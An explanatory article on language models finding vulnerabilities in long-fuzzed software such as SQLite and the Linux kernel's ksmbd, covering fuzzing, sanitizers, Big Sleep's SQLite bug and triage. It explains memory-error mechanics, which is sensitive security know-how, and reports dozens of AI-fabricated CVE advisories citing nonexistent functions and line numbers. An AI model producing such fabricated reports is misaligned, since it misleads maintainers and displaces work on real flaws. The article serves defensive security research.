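# Vulnerabilities that AI systems found in heavily fuzzed, mature software

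## How mature software is tested, and how language models search for bugs

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to crash a server, read private data or run code on someone else's machine. Much of the most critical software is old, free and open source, including the SQLite database, the OpenSSL encryption library, the FFmpeg media library and the Linux kernel. Experts have audited this code for decades. Computers also test much of it around the clock by fuzzing, which means running a program on very many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Since late 2024, large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have still found vulnerabilities in this software, at first one at a time and by 2026 in large numbers. Judging these finds requires knowing what the earlier testing could have caught, so this section describes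 that testing first.

### Memory errors

Most of these programs are written in C or C++, where the programmer manages memory by hand. The program requests a block of memory, uses it, and then gives it back ("frees" it). The language doesn't check that a write lands inside the block, or that the program hasn't already freed the block. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, classes such languages as memory-unsafe. Together with the FBI and agencies from Australia and Canada, it examined 172 critical open-source projects and found memory-unsafe code in 52% of them. The Linux kernel is mostly memory-unsafe code. In memory-safe languages such as Python, Go or Rust, the compiler or interpreter manages memory instead of the programmer.

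If a program reserves room for eight numbers and then writes a ninth, the ninth overwrites whatever is stored after them in memory, which may be a length, a permission flag, or the address of the code to run next. If the ninth number came from a file or a network packet, whoever sent it chose the value that gets written there.

A use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, is less obvious. MITRE's *CWE-416*, the entry for this error in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives a short example. When a program runs into an error, it frees a block of memory and sets a flag to record that it has aborted. Later it checks the flag and passes the same block to the function that writes the log. By then the block may have been reassigned to another part of the program, so the old pointer (a stored memory address) now points to that part's data. Reading through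 the pointer can leak secrets, and writing through it can corrupt the data. If the data includes a function's address, a carefully chosen write can make the program run an attacker's code.

Often a bug's only visible effect is a crash. The crash still matters because it can lead to an attack. NSA's *Software Memory Safety* (2023) explains that an attacker who has one crashing input can study the code and work out what a more carefully crafted input would do. This work is exploit development, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* treats as a separate ability from finding the flaw.

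### One cycle of fuzzing

Modern fuzzers are coverage-guided: they keep and mutate the inputs that reach code not reached before. The manual of a widely used one, LLVM's *libFuzzer*, sets out the parts. Someone first writes a harness, the small program that connects the fuzzer to the code under test. It accepts an array of bytes and hands them to some function of the library, say the one that decodes PNG images. The tester usually adds a few small images as seeds. Then the cycle runs:

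1. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection, the corpus.
2. It mutates the input by flipping a bit, deleting some bytes or splicing two inputs together.
3. The harness runs the decoder on the result.
4. Instrumentation that the compiler has built into the decoder records which branches of the code ran. If the input reached a new one, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus.
5. If the program crashed, the fuzzer writes the guilty input to disk and stops. Otherwise it begins again.

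The fuzzer's success depends mostly on the feedback in step 4. LLVM's manual gives a simple example, a function that crashes only on the three characters "HI!", which it checks one after another. Three bytes have about 16.8 million possible values, so blind guessing would take a long time. But an input that starts with "H" reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and builds on it. In the manual's sample run, the last progress line before the crash is for input number 1,832.

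A fuzzer can test only the code that its harness reaches, so a project can be fuzzed for years while some of its important functions go untested. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes how a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a multimedia framework on many Linux desktops, in December 2024, after seven years of continuous fuzzing. GStreamer had two active fuzzers, compared with OpenSSL's 139, and together they covered about 19% of its code. DjVuLibre, a library that came by default with Ubuntu's document viewer, was missing from the fuzzing build.

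The other essential part is the sanitizer, instrumentation that stops the program when it misuses memory. Without it, many memory errors cause no crash. For example, a write one byte past the end of a block may land in unused space, and the program carries on. AddressSanitizer is the usual sanitizer for C and C++. The Linux kernel has its own version, KASAN, which the kernel documentation describes in *The Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN)*. In its generic mode, KASAN keeps one "shadow" byte for every eight bytes of memory. A shadow value of 0 means that the kernel may use all eight bytes, a value from 1 to 7 means that it may use only that many from the start, and a negative value means that it may use none, for instance because it has freed them. The compiler inserts a check of the shadow byte before each memory access. KASAN also holds freed blocks in quarantine before they can be reused,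 so that they are still marked as freed if the kernel accesses them by mistake.

A sanitizer gives the tester a crash oracle, an automatic check that shows whether a claimed memory bug is real. This is why Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, can put the false-positive rate of Google's fuzzing service near zero. A sanitizer report establishes that a particular input misuses memory in a particular build of the program, but a run without a report doesn't show that untried inputs are safe. Sanitizers can also miss logic errors, since a program that accepts a forged certificate may break no memory rule. Fuzzing can catch some of these errors if the tester has another way to recognise a wrong answer. Google (2017), for example, lists a mishandled carry in OpenSSL's arithmetic among its early finds.

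### What coverage leaves out

Consider five lines of C, a simplified variant of an example from GitHub:

```c
unsigned pages(unsigned length, unsigned padding) {
    unsigned room = 4312 - padding;
    unsigned count = length / room;
    return count;
}
```

This function has no branches, so the first input covers all of it. It crashes only when `padding` is exactly 4312, because the program then divides by zero. On most machines `padding` can take about 4.3 billion values. If a fuzzer drew them evenly at random, ten million runs would have about a 1 in 430 chance of hitting 4312. Real fuzzers favour small numbers, round numbers and the edges of ranges, but 4312 is none of these. Coverage doesn't guide the fuzzer towards it either. An input with padding 4311 produces the same coverage record as one with padding 7, so the fuzzer discards both, whereas each correct character in the "HI!" function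 added new coverage. In GitHub's original, the coverage tool had counted 1,910 executions of the faulty function without a crash, and there could have been millions more without one.

One partial remedy is the "value profile" mode in LLVM's fuzzer, which treats new values in comparisons as new coverage. It is off by default, can halve the fuzzer's speed and may make the corpus several times larger. The function above makes no comparisons, so the mode would help there only if the tester also turned on division tracing.

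Fuzzers can also miss bugs that depend on the order in which a program runs its blocks of code, because ordinary coverage records only that execution passed from one block to the next. They also depend on speed, so they typically allow an input between one and ten milliseconds, and many limit its size. GitHub cites a bug in the XML library libxml2 that needs an input of more than two gigabytes, and one in the PDF library Poppler whose demonstration ran for twelve hours.

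### Fuzzing around the clock

OSS-Fuzz, which Google launched in 2016, runs this cycle continuously and for free on open-source projects. Five months in, Google was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day for 47 projects and had already found bugs in SQLite and FFmpeg. As of May 2025, Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page put the total at over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Ding and Le Goues examined 23,907 of the bugs in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* and found that the service often caught them quickly and developers often patched them quickly. Some projects, especially SQLite, also have large test suites of their own.

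If fuzzers catch the bugs they are good at finding soon after programmers introduce them, then residual bugs, those still present after long testing and review, will disproportionately be in code that the harnesses don't reach or depend on values that coverage doesn't distinguish.

Programs use the Linux kernel through system calls, such as those that open a file or send a packet, so it has to be fuzzed differently from a library function that takes a file. A coverage-guided kernel fuzzer called syzkaller generates short programs made up of sequences of system calls. It runs them in virtual machines so that a crash destroys only a disposable copy. It builds the sequences from written descriptions of the calls, which partly replace a harness. Because some crashes are hard to reproduce, it keeps up to a hundred logs for each type of crash.

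Syzbot is an automated service that builds fresh kernels, runs syzkaller on them and emails the results. It has reported more than 13,500 bugs since 2017, according to its developers Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues in *Syzbot BoF (2025)*. In 2025 they were still extending it to cover the kernel's Rust code and, in a project then under review, internal functions that a fuzzer could call directly.

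### Three ways of using a language model

The simplest method is to paste source code into the model's prompt and ask for vulnerabilities. Without running the code, the model can infer from the arithmetic that `padding` might equal 4312, a value that a fuzzer would have to hit by luck. But nothing checks the model's answers, so they can include false alarms. NSA makes the same complaint about static analysis tools, an older family of tools that examine source code without executing it. They can cover all of the code, but they raise many false alarms. A person also has to choose which code goes into the prompt, and a good choice hints at where the bug is. OpenAI's o3 model found a bug in ksmbd, the kernel's file server, this way.

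A model can also work as an agent. The program around the model, called the scaffold, then gives the model tools, returns the output of each command and lets it choose the next. Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, and its AI company, Google DeepMind, built an early agent called Big Sleep, which had a code browser and a debugger. They used it for variant analysis, which means looking for bugs similar to one that has already been fixed. They reasoned that a known bug gives the model a concrete theory to start from and removes much of the ambiguity of an open-ended search.

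*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how, by April 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, no longer needed to give the model a starting point. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and give the model a one-paragraph prompt that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability. The model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then search different files, so that they do not all find the same bug. Each agent reads the code, looks for possible vulnerabilities and runs the program to test them, adding debugging code where needed. It then produces either a bug report with an input that triggers the bug or a statement that it found nothing. A final agent checks whether each reported bug is real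 and important.

Carlini and colleagues hold that AddressSanitizer perfectly separates real bugs from hallucinated ones, which is fair for memory errors in the program as people actually run it. But an agent can also write a test program that calls an internal function in a way the real software never does, and the sanitizer will then report a real memory error that no attacker could trigger. The researchers focused on memory bugs partly because such bugs are easy to prove, so the public record of finds leans towards the flaws that are easiest to confirm.

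In the remaining method, the model writes new harnesses and a fuzzer does the searching. Google has used models this way in OSS-Fuzz since 2023, and Kilian and Ingram say this has widened coverage and found new vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and other software. The sanitizer still detects the errors, but a harness that misuses the library can cause crashes that don't reflect a bug in the library. This method is also cheaper than continuously scanning large repositories with the strongest models, which most projects can't afford, according to Kilian and Ingram, who have a fuzzing service to promote.

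With any of these methods, the same prompt gives different results on different runs. A language model generates text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. An agent that begins with "check the parser" rather than "check the allocator" opens a different file, sees different output, and may spend the rest of its run on a different part of the code. Researchers therefore repeat their runs and measure the hit rate, the share of independent runs in which the model reports a given real bug. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know in advance which run will succeed, and one run that finds nothing is weak evidence that there was no bug to find.

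### Triage and CVEs

Each report that reaches a maintainer needs triage, which means deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and who must fix it. For example, *[RFC] VEGA*, a 2026 proposal for handling kernel bugs that language models find, calls for reproducing the problem, searching the mailing lists for duplicates, checking that nobody has already fixed it, and reporting anything with serious security impact privately before publishing it. A false positive is a report of a vulnerability that is not one, either because the reported behaviour does not occur or because it is an ordinary bug without security consequences. The confirmation rate is the share of reported vulnerabilities that maintainers accept as vulnerabilities.

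Accurate reports also take time to handle. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who said that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. The number then rose to perhaps ten a week, an increase he attributed to "AI slop". In early 2026 the list was getting five to ten reports a day. Most of these were correct, and the list had to bring in more maintainers.

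Many confirmed vulnerabilities receive a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities; the two-gigabyte bug in libxml2 is CVE-2022-40303. The entry gives the flaw a common name but does not by itself show that it is serious, or even real. The organizations that assign CVEs also change. Solar Designer (2026) recalls in *syzkaller "Reporting Linux kernel bugs" out of date* that MITRE and the Linux distributors could assign CVEs to kernel bugs before the kernel project became its own numbering authority. Counts of CVEs from different projects or periods are therefore poor measures of danger.

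When a model finds a bug that years of testing missed, there are several possible explanations. Perhaps no harness ever reached the code, in which case a fuzzer with a better harness might have found the bug too. The Big Sleep team thought in 2024 that a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably be at least as effective as its agent. Perhaps the fuzzers ran the faulty line constantly but never with the one harmful value, in which case the model did something that coverage can't guide a fuzzer to do. Or perhaps the model succeeded once among a great many runs and wrong reports, and an equal effort by other means would have found as much. The explanation may differ between programs, and it depends on details of the bug and the search that headlines about decades-old flaws leave out.

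## SQLite: the Big Sleep finding of 2024 and the reports of 2026

SQLite is a database engine that runs inside other programs, without a server, and stores each database in a single file. Phones and web browsers depend on it. Its developers, a small team led by D. Richard Hipp, test it far more heavily than most open-source projects test their code. Fuzzers had been running on it for about ten years when Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory error in it in October 2024. Since then, the project has also received large numbers of AI-generated bug reports, of which some were useful, many were trivial, and some described bugs that never existed.

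### SQLite's own tests

In May 2023, at version 3.42.0, the SQLite library had about 155,800 lines of C, and the project had about 92 million lines of test code, 590 times as much. The tests form four separately maintained systems. Developers use the TCL tests, named after a scripting language, day to day. These comprise 51,445 cases, many of which run several times with different settings. TH3 is a proprietary suite of 50,362 cases, which expand to about 2.4 million tests in a full-coverage run and about 248.5 million before a release. The two suites are unconnected, so one may catch bugs that the other misses. The third system sends 7.2 million queries to SQLite and four other databases, including PostgreSQL and Oracle, and checks that they all give the same answers. The fourth is a fuzzer, dbsqlfuzz.

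Many of the tests simulate failures. To simulate a device running out of memory, for example, a test makes SQLite's first request for memory fail and checks whether SQLite handles the failure correctly. It then repeats the operation with the second request failing, then the third, until the operation finishes without reaching the simulated failure. Similar loops simulate disk errors and power cuts.

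TH3 also exists to reach a very strict standard of test coverage called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. SQLite's example for comparing coverage levels is a line of C that adds one to a counter if `a` is greater than `b` and `c` is not 25. A single test that executes any part of the line gives full statement coverage. Branch coverage takes three tests: one where `a` is too small, one where `a` is large enough but `c` is 25, and one where both conditions hold. Voss explains in *Six Bugs That Never Existed* that for MC/DC, the tests must show each condition changing the outcome while the others stay the same, so a decision with four conditions needs at least five tests. Aviation authorities set this standard for the most critical flight software, and SQLite has met it since August 2009.

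The 100% figure applies to the core of SQLite and leaves out extensions, such as those for text search. And MC/DC is about the outcomes of conditions, so it sets no requirements for a line that only does arithmetic, such as the division by `room` in the last section's five-line example.

SQLite's developers also acknowledge that full coverage discourages defensive code, meaning checks for situations that the programmer believes to be impossible, because no test can trigger those checks. If the programmer is wrong, the omitted check would have prevented the damage. As a compromise, SQLite keeps these checks but wraps them in special macros. In most test builds the macro raises an error if the "impossible" happens, and in the released program it behaves like an ordinary condition.

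Resistance to hostile input became a concern for SQLite only in 2014, when Michal Zalewski's fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), began to find many problems in it. Most were failed assertions. An assertion states a condition that must hold at that point in the code, and a debug build stops if it doesn't. AFL also found a fair number of crashes and a few wrong answers. It was part of SQLite's standard testing from 2015 until July 2019, when better fuzzers replaced it.

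SQLite's main fuzzer is dbsqlfuzz, which the developers have run since late 2018. Earlier fuzzers mutated either the SQL (the language programs use to query a database) or the database file. Dbsqlfuzz mutates both at once, so it can find errors that occur only when a particular query runs on a particular damaged file. The developers give its speed as about a billion tests a day in one place and 500 million in another. The lower figure is based on 16 cores each running 400 tests a second, which comes to about 550 million a day. After the developers started using dbsqlfuzz, reports from outside fuzzers all but stopped. OSS-Fuzz no longer finds old bugs in SQLite, though it occasionally finds a mistake in newly added code.

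### The search

Google Project Zero had noticed that attackers kept exploiting variants of bugs that developers had already patched. Fuzzing evidently wasn't catching those variants, and attackers seemed to find it worthwhile to search by hand, so variant analysis was an obvious task for an agent. The team chose SQLite as its first large real-world target because Team Atlanta, a competitor in a US government contest for AI security tools, had recently found a null-pointer bug there, and the team wanted to see whether it could find a more serious one.

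The team gathered recent commits to SQLite's source code and manually removed trivial and documentation-only changes. For each remaining commit, it gave the agent the developer's message and the changed lines, and asked it to look through the current code for related problems that the change might have left unfixed. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model and used a debug build of SQLite with assertions switched on.

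### The bug

The bug was in the code for `generate_series`, a virtual table that produces a sequence of numbers from a start, a stop and a step. Queries treat a virtual table like an ordinary one, but its rows come from a function. Before running a query on `generate_series`, SQLite passes a list of the query's constraints, such as "start equals 1", to the function `seriesBestIndex`, which identifies the ones it can use to produce the rows efficiently.

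Each constraint has a field called `iColumn`, which holds the number of the column it applies to. Columns are numbered from zero. In `generate_series`, the generated number is column 0, followed by start, stop and step. Every row also has an identifier, the rowid, which isn't one of the numbered columns. For a constraint on the rowid, SQLite sets `iColumn` to -1. This is a sentinel value, a special number that means "no numbered column" in a field that otherwise holds column numbers. All code that uses the field has to allow for it.

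Simplified, the faulty part of `seriesBestIndex` did this for each constraint in turn:

```c
int aIdx[7];
/* for constraint number i: */
iCol = constraint->iColumn - 1;
if (usable && is_equality)
    aIdx[iCol] = i;
```

The subtraction makes start, stop and step the first three entries of the array `aIdx`. With the rowid it gives a negative position.

| Constraint on | `iColumn` | `iCol` | Where the function writes |
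|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | first entry of `aIdx` |
| stop | 2 | 1 | second entry |
| step | 3 | 2 | third entry |
| rowid | -1 | -2 | two places before the array begins |

For a rowid constraint, the function therefore wrote to the memory just before the array. In the team's release build, that memory held part of the pointer to the current constraint. The write replaced the lower half of the address with a small number, and the function would follow the damaged pointer in the next loop iteration. The team judged this likely to be exploitable, but noted that memory layout depends on the compiler and its settings.

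SQLite's developers had placed an assertion directly after the subtraction, requiring `iCol` to be between 0 and 2. In a debug build, a rowid constraint failed this assertion and stopped the program before the write. Release builds omit assertions, so the write went ahead. A defensive check of the kind SQLite uses elsewhere would have remained in the release build.

### How the agent got there

The agent started with a different suspicion. The commit in the successful run was a fairly large change to how SQLite handles conditions shared by several branches of an OR in queries on virtual tables. The agent read the change sensibly and guessed that the most likely vulnerability was in two query planner functions that the commit had modified. After reading more code, it tried to check this guess by running an altered version of a test from the commit. The test didn't run because it needed a virtual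 table from the TCL extension, which the team's build didn't include.

The agent realized it needed another virtual table. It searched the source for those included in its build, found several, and chose `generate_series` "as a starting point". A few steps later, it wrote a query to trigger what it vaguely called incorrect constraint handling. The query passed through the planner function it suspected, but that function then called `seriesBestIndex`, where the assertion failed.

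The agent explained the bug well only after the crash. It traced the failure to `iColumn`, worked out that a constraint on the rowid would set the field to -1, and wrote a one-line query to test that case. The query crashed the program, and the agent produced a report that the team considered almost ready to send. The team reported the bug in early October to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day.

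The agent found the bug by choosing a promising area, running an experiment there and understanding the result, rather than by deducing from the source code that a sentinel value would break this function. The debug build mattered a great deal because the failed assertion served as the crash oracle and showed which line to look at. Chance also played some part, since the agent might have kept testing its original idea with the commit's own example if the TCL extension had been present. But the team often saw the model go straight to `generate_series` when it needed a test case, so the choice of table was less accidental than this one run suggests. Google Project Zero doesn't report how many runs found nothing, so the hit rate is unknown.

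The model's general knowledge of SQLite also helped. The team said that the agent seemed to know a lot more about the program than they did, and that even with the explanation, it was not trivial for them to see how to trigger the bug. This flaw was almost certainly not in the agent's training data, because it was new and unreported.

### Why the fuzzers missed it

Although a one-line query could trigger the crash, years of fuzzing had missed it, mainly because of how the fuzzers were configured. OSS-Fuzz built its SQLite harness without the `generate_series` extension, so its fuzzers could not have reached the function however long they ran. Another harness, `fuzzershell.c`, contained an older version of `seriesBestIndex` that didn't have the bug. SQLite's collection of AFL material included a setup for the same command-line program that the agent had tested, but apparently few people used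 it.

The team then tried to find the bug with AFL. It followed SQLite's instructions, aimed the fuzzer at the command-line program, and checked that the starting corpus contained both `generate_series` and `rowid`. After 150 CPU-hours, AFL had found nothing. The team made the task easier, for instance by adding the necessary words to the fuzzer's dictionary, and concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if the corpus contained an example very close to the crashing query.

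The table above helps explain why. An equality constraint on start and one on the rowid run the same lines of the faulty code in the same order, and only the number differs. A fuzzer that already has the first query in its corpus therefore gets no signal that changing one word would cause a crash. AFL also works badly on SQL in general because it mutates text byte by byte. Most of the results aren't valid SQL, so SQLite's parser rejects them before they reach deeper code.

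It is doubtful that this failed attempt proves much. SQLite's developers run dbsqlfuzz continuously on about 16 cores, which complete 150 CPU-hours in less than ten hours. The Big Sleep team also used a fuzzer that SQLite had replaced five years earlier. A generator that produced valid SQL, used the names of the built-in virtual tables and treated the rowid as another column would try a rowid constraint on each of those tables within a few hundred queries. The team presumably had this sort of tool in mind when it judged that a fuzzer made for the target would probably do at least as well.

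However, nobody had used such a tool on this function, which would have required someone to decide that `generate_series` was worth including. The agent made that choice itself, based on its knowledge of SQLite, after its first plan failed. In this case, it did the job of a good harness writer at least as much as it outperformed a fuzzer.

The bug was also new, which further weakens it as an example of AI finding a flaw in heavily tested code. Google Project Zero caught it in development code, before any official release. The team saw this as the main promise of the method, since attackers can't exploit a bug that developers fix before they ship it. But the bug had only just entered the code, so it had not withstood decades of testing. It was also in an extension, and SQLite's 100% coverage figure is for the core. SQLite's description of its tests therefore doesn't support Voss's claim that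 they had exercised every branch of the function many thousands of times.

The team described its results as highly experimental, but it believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software.

### CVE-2025-6965 and SQLite's threat model

Big Sleep's next SQLite bug, unlike the one from 2024, affected released versions. Google announced it in July 2025 as CVE-2025-6965, a critical flaw that it said only "threat actors" had known about and were about to use. Google said it had stopped them in time by combining threat intelligence with Big Sleep, and believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attack. The attackers' interest strengthens the case that the bug was worth finding. But if the researchers knew from the intelligence roughly what the attackers were working on, the agent had a much narrower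 search than in 2024, and the find is weaker evidence of what an agent can do unprompted.

SQLite's developers describe the same bug in much milder terms. They write in their list of CVEs that an attacker who can inject their own SQL into an application might cause an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, and that SQLite might then read past the end of an array. The developers fixed the bug on 27 June 2025 and released version 3.50.2 the next day. SQLite's *Recent News* (2026) describes that version as a patch for "minor problems".

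The disagreement comes from SQLite's threat model, its assumptions about what an attacker can do. The developers hold that every past vulnerability in the library required the attacker either to run SQL of their choice or to get an application to open a malicious database file. In most applications, the programmers write the SQL, so an attacker who can insert SQL has already exploited another serious flaw. Such an attacker can also bring the system down without a bug, because many valid queries will use up all the processor time or memory. SQLite's developers therefore treat a query that crashes the library as a bug to fix, but hardly ever as a vulnerability.

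This reasoning works well for crashes, but less well for memory errors that might let an attacker go from running queries to running code, or for programs designed to accept SQL from strangers. SQLite's developers give the example of web browsers that let a page run queries inside a sandbox. Google and SQLite may therefore both be right about CVE-2025-6965, Google about some target that attackers had in view and SQLite about the typical application. The developers' own list also includes exceptions to their rule. They write that an attacker could reach CVE-2022-35737 only by getting an application to pass a string of more than two billion bytes to certain functions, not through SQL or a corrupt database.

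The threat model makes SQLite an awkward place to measure how accurate bug-finding tools are. Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on SQLite*, a leaderboard with results from April 2026, lists seven methods:

| Method | Vulnerabilities reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| B3 | 99 | 0 |
| A1 | 72 | 0 |
| B5 | 43 | 1 |
| B2 | 32 | 0 |
| Sailor | 12 | 0 |
| B4 | 10 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 |

Together the methods made 268 reports, perhaps with some overlap, and one was confirmed, a rate of about 0.4%. The leaderboard doesn't define confirmation, so the other 267 may be a mixture of bugs that don't exist, real bugs that don't affect security, and bugs that nobody could reproduce. A tool that found only ordinary bugs could help SQLite a good deal and still score zero. Even so, anyone who had to check the 99 reports from the method that made the most would have found no vulnerability.

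### The rush after version 3.53.0

Machine-made reports had begun to annoy people on SQLite's forum before 2026. In September 2025, some complained that two users were filling it with reports of obscure problems in extensions, and Hipp (2025) responded with new guidelines for all bug reporters. One of the two users protested that he was human. He also praised the developers for consistently fixing the bugs he reported within 24 hours, so his reports apparently described real but unimportant bugs.

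The volume of reports grew after version 3.53.0 came out on 9 April 2026. Four patch releases followed in 15 weeks. The release notes for the first two, on 5 May and 3 June, list only user-reported problems. SQLite (2026) describes the fixes in version 3.53.3, of 26 June, as "mostly coming from AIs", and SQLite (2026) repeats the phrase for version 3.53.4, of 24 July.

The number of patches proves little by itself, since version 3.50.0 also needed four within nine weeks in the summer of 2025. But the source of the reports had changed by June 2026, when most of the problems that SQLite's developers thought worth fixing in a patch release came from AI tools. The notes don't describe any of these problems as vulnerabilities. Among that spring's fixes, the CVE list includes one real memory error, a write past the end of a buffer, which version 3.53.2 corrected. To exploit it, an attacker had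 to be able to run SQL in an application with the text-search extension enabled and a protective setting switched off. The error has two CVE numbers, which SQLite's developers say refer to exactly the same problem.

In *Forum split* (2026), Hipp announced on 17 May that the existing forum was for human users and that machine-generated bug reports now had their own forum. He counted reports from fuzzers, static analysers and AI agents as machine-generated. He also moved a batch of "(alleged)" bugs that one person had posted earlier that day. The new forum's introduction, *About This Forum*, attributes the split to an increase in low-quality AI-generated reports and to the wish to spare ordinary users an "avalanche" of corner cases. One regular reader thanked Hipp, saying that the AI posts had made it unpleasant even to look at the list of topics.

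The developers kept reading the reports. A few days after the split, they added a file of instructions for AI agents to the source code (quoted in Willison, 2026, *sqlite AGENTS.md*). The developers do not accept code written by agents, but they do accept bug reports that include a test case reproducing the problem. Agents may also attach a possible fix as an illustration, but the human developers then write their own. Within days, the developers made the rule on code stricter by deleting the word "currently". Willison saw that the reports on the new forum varied in quality and that Hipp was resolving them with a flurry of changes to the code.

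Requiring a reproducible test case moves part of the triage to the person who sends the report. A model can invent a vulnerability in seconds, but it can't produce a test case that makes SQLite crash if the bug doesn't exist. The developers still have to decide which of the real crashes matter and which are trivial.

An important bug that 15 years of tests had missed came to light that year through a customer's unusual workload on a large number of machines. The bug, which the developers fixed in March 2026, could corrupt a database if two operations in different threads happened with a particular timing. SQLite (2026) later recounted on Hacker News that the only application its developers knew to have hit the bug belonged to the networking company Tailscale. Tailscale's software was tidying the database's log four times a second from a separate thread, and one or two of its many servers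 ran into the problem about once a month. SQLite's developers couldn't reproduce it until they wrote debugging code to force the timing.

### CVEs for bugs that did not exist

On 29 July 2026, security analysts began writing to Hipp about alarming new CVEs in SQLite. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026), Hipp put their number at "many dozen". Nobody had yet checked them all, but none in a random sample had proved valid. The Linux company SUSE told him that it had checked many of them with Claude, which classified them as fabricated.

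Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, checked six of the 2026 reports for the security company JFrog. All six were about alleged use-after-free bugs, with severity scores from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10. He compared each advisory with the source code of the versions it named, then compiled those versions with AddressSanitizer and ran the advisory's demonstration.

| CVE | Score | What the source code showed | What the demonstration did |
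|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | The function at fault did not exist in the version named | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | The release with the supposed fix had not changed the file | Failed as invalid SQL |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | The lines cited were a comment and an unrelated memory request | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | The function at fault did not exist in the version named | Failed as malformed data |
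| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | The lines cited were past line 3,500 of a file with 2,706 lines | Failed as malformed data |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | SQLite clears the pointer immediately after freeing the memory | Ran normally |

These are clear false positives, since the behaviour the advisories described does not occur. Several would still have deceived a hurried reader, because they named functions that exist in other versions of SQLite and described a type of error that is common in C. A detector of AI-written text also flagged the advisories when Berger ran them through it, but such detectors are unreliable, and the made-up functions and line numbers are much better evidence. In a wider check of 55 advisories from the same GitHub account, Berger's team found 54 fabrications and one real bug.

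The false entries got through because nobody had to reproduce the bugs. Anyone can send MITRE a description through a public form and propose a severity score. The US National Vulnerability Database used to have experts examine each new entry, but Berger says this ended in February 2024, when a surge of reports led the agency in charge to pause its detailed analysis. Red Hat, another Linux company, gave one of the six the maximum score of 10, then lowered it to 7.6 a day later. Many companies rank their repairs automatically by these scores, so a fictitious bug with a high score can displace work on real ones.

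Hipp said that MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers about the entries. The fake CVEs had been taken down by 4 August, after several organizations objected. A forum user suggested that SQLite apply to become its own numbering authority, which would let it control which CVEs appear under its name. Hipp looked at the requirements and declined, saying "I think I have enough process in my life already." SQLite's list still includes the six CVEs that Berger examined, with the comment that nobody can reproduce them and that they appear to be AI hallucinations.

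Unreliable CVEs predate language models. SQLite's CVE list marks ten entries from 2021 to 2023 as not being bugs in SQLite. Nine concern other people's software, and the tenth is labelled misinformation. The developers have long complained that the system rewards people for the number and severity of the CVEs they file. In 2026, however, one account could produce dozens of detailed but entirely fictitious advisories within days, and each still took a person some time to disprove.

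### After July

The rush of reports seems to have eased by late summer. In August, Voss reported that the rate had dropped and that the maintainer called the remaining reports "increasingly insignificant". Voss's account is not fully reliable, since it counts three patch releases after 3.53.0 and SQLite lists four. The draft notes for SQLite's next feature release, version 3.54.0 (2026), are dated 15 October. They list new functions and speed improvements and do not mention AI reports, but this is only weak evidence that the rush eased, because notes for a feature release mostly describe features.

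The fall in both the number and the importance of reports would be expected if the tools of mid-2026 had found most of what they could find in SQLite. AFL similarly found many bugs after 2014 and very few later, but bugs remained, and dbsqlfuzz then found some that earlier fuzzers had missed. People may also have sent fewer reports because the novelty had worn off, or because a separate forum and a demand for test cases discouraged them.

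## ksmbd: a use-after-free in the Linux kernel found with o3

OpenAI's o3 model found a bug in ksmbd, a file server inside the Linux kernel, without running anything, whereas Big Sleep found its SQLite bug by running the program until an assertion failed. The security researcher Sean Heelan sent o3 the same source code a hundred times, and one answer correctly described a use-after-free he had not known about. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025) also gives figures for how often the model was right and wrong, which Google did not publish for Big Sleep. However, ksmbd was far younger than SQLite, and fuzzers had covered much less of it.

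### A file server inside the kernel

SMB is the protocol that Windows computers use to share files over a network. Linux machines usually offer it through Samba, which runs as an ordinary program. ksmbd does the core of the same job inside the kernel, for speed. It joined the kernel in version 5.15. Its developers meant it to extend Samba rather than replace it, as Corbet reported in *5.15 Merge window, part 1* (2021). Namjae Jeon, its creator and maintainer, wrote in *ksmbd status update* (2024) that it is used in router software, network cameras, smart whiteboards, and Linux distributions such as Ubuntu and Debian.

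The security company Doyensec notes in *ksmbd vulnerability research* (2025) that ksmbd is off by default. But when an administrator turns it on, other computers on the network can send requests directly to kernel code, where a memory error endangers the whole machine.

ksmbd has one thread per connection to read incoming requests and put them in a queue. Worker threads then process several requests at once. A client logs in with a "session setup" request, opens, reads and writes files, and leaves with a "logoff" request. ksmbd keeps a record of each login, called a session. The session contains a pointer, `sess->user`, to a separate record of the user's account. Since version 3 of SMB, a client can also open a second connection and bind it to a session that it already has, so that both connections carry its traffic. Two workers may then be using the same `sess->user` at the same moment.

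### The bug Heelan already knew

Heelan had been auditing ksmbd by hand, partly as a break from building tools around language models. When o3 came out, he decided to test it on a bug that he had already found, CVE-2025-37778. The bug is in the code for Kerberos, a login system common in company networks. Simplified, and with plainer names, the code was:

```c
if (session_already_valid)
    free_user(sess->user);

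if (kerberos_login(sess) != OK)
    return ERROR;
```

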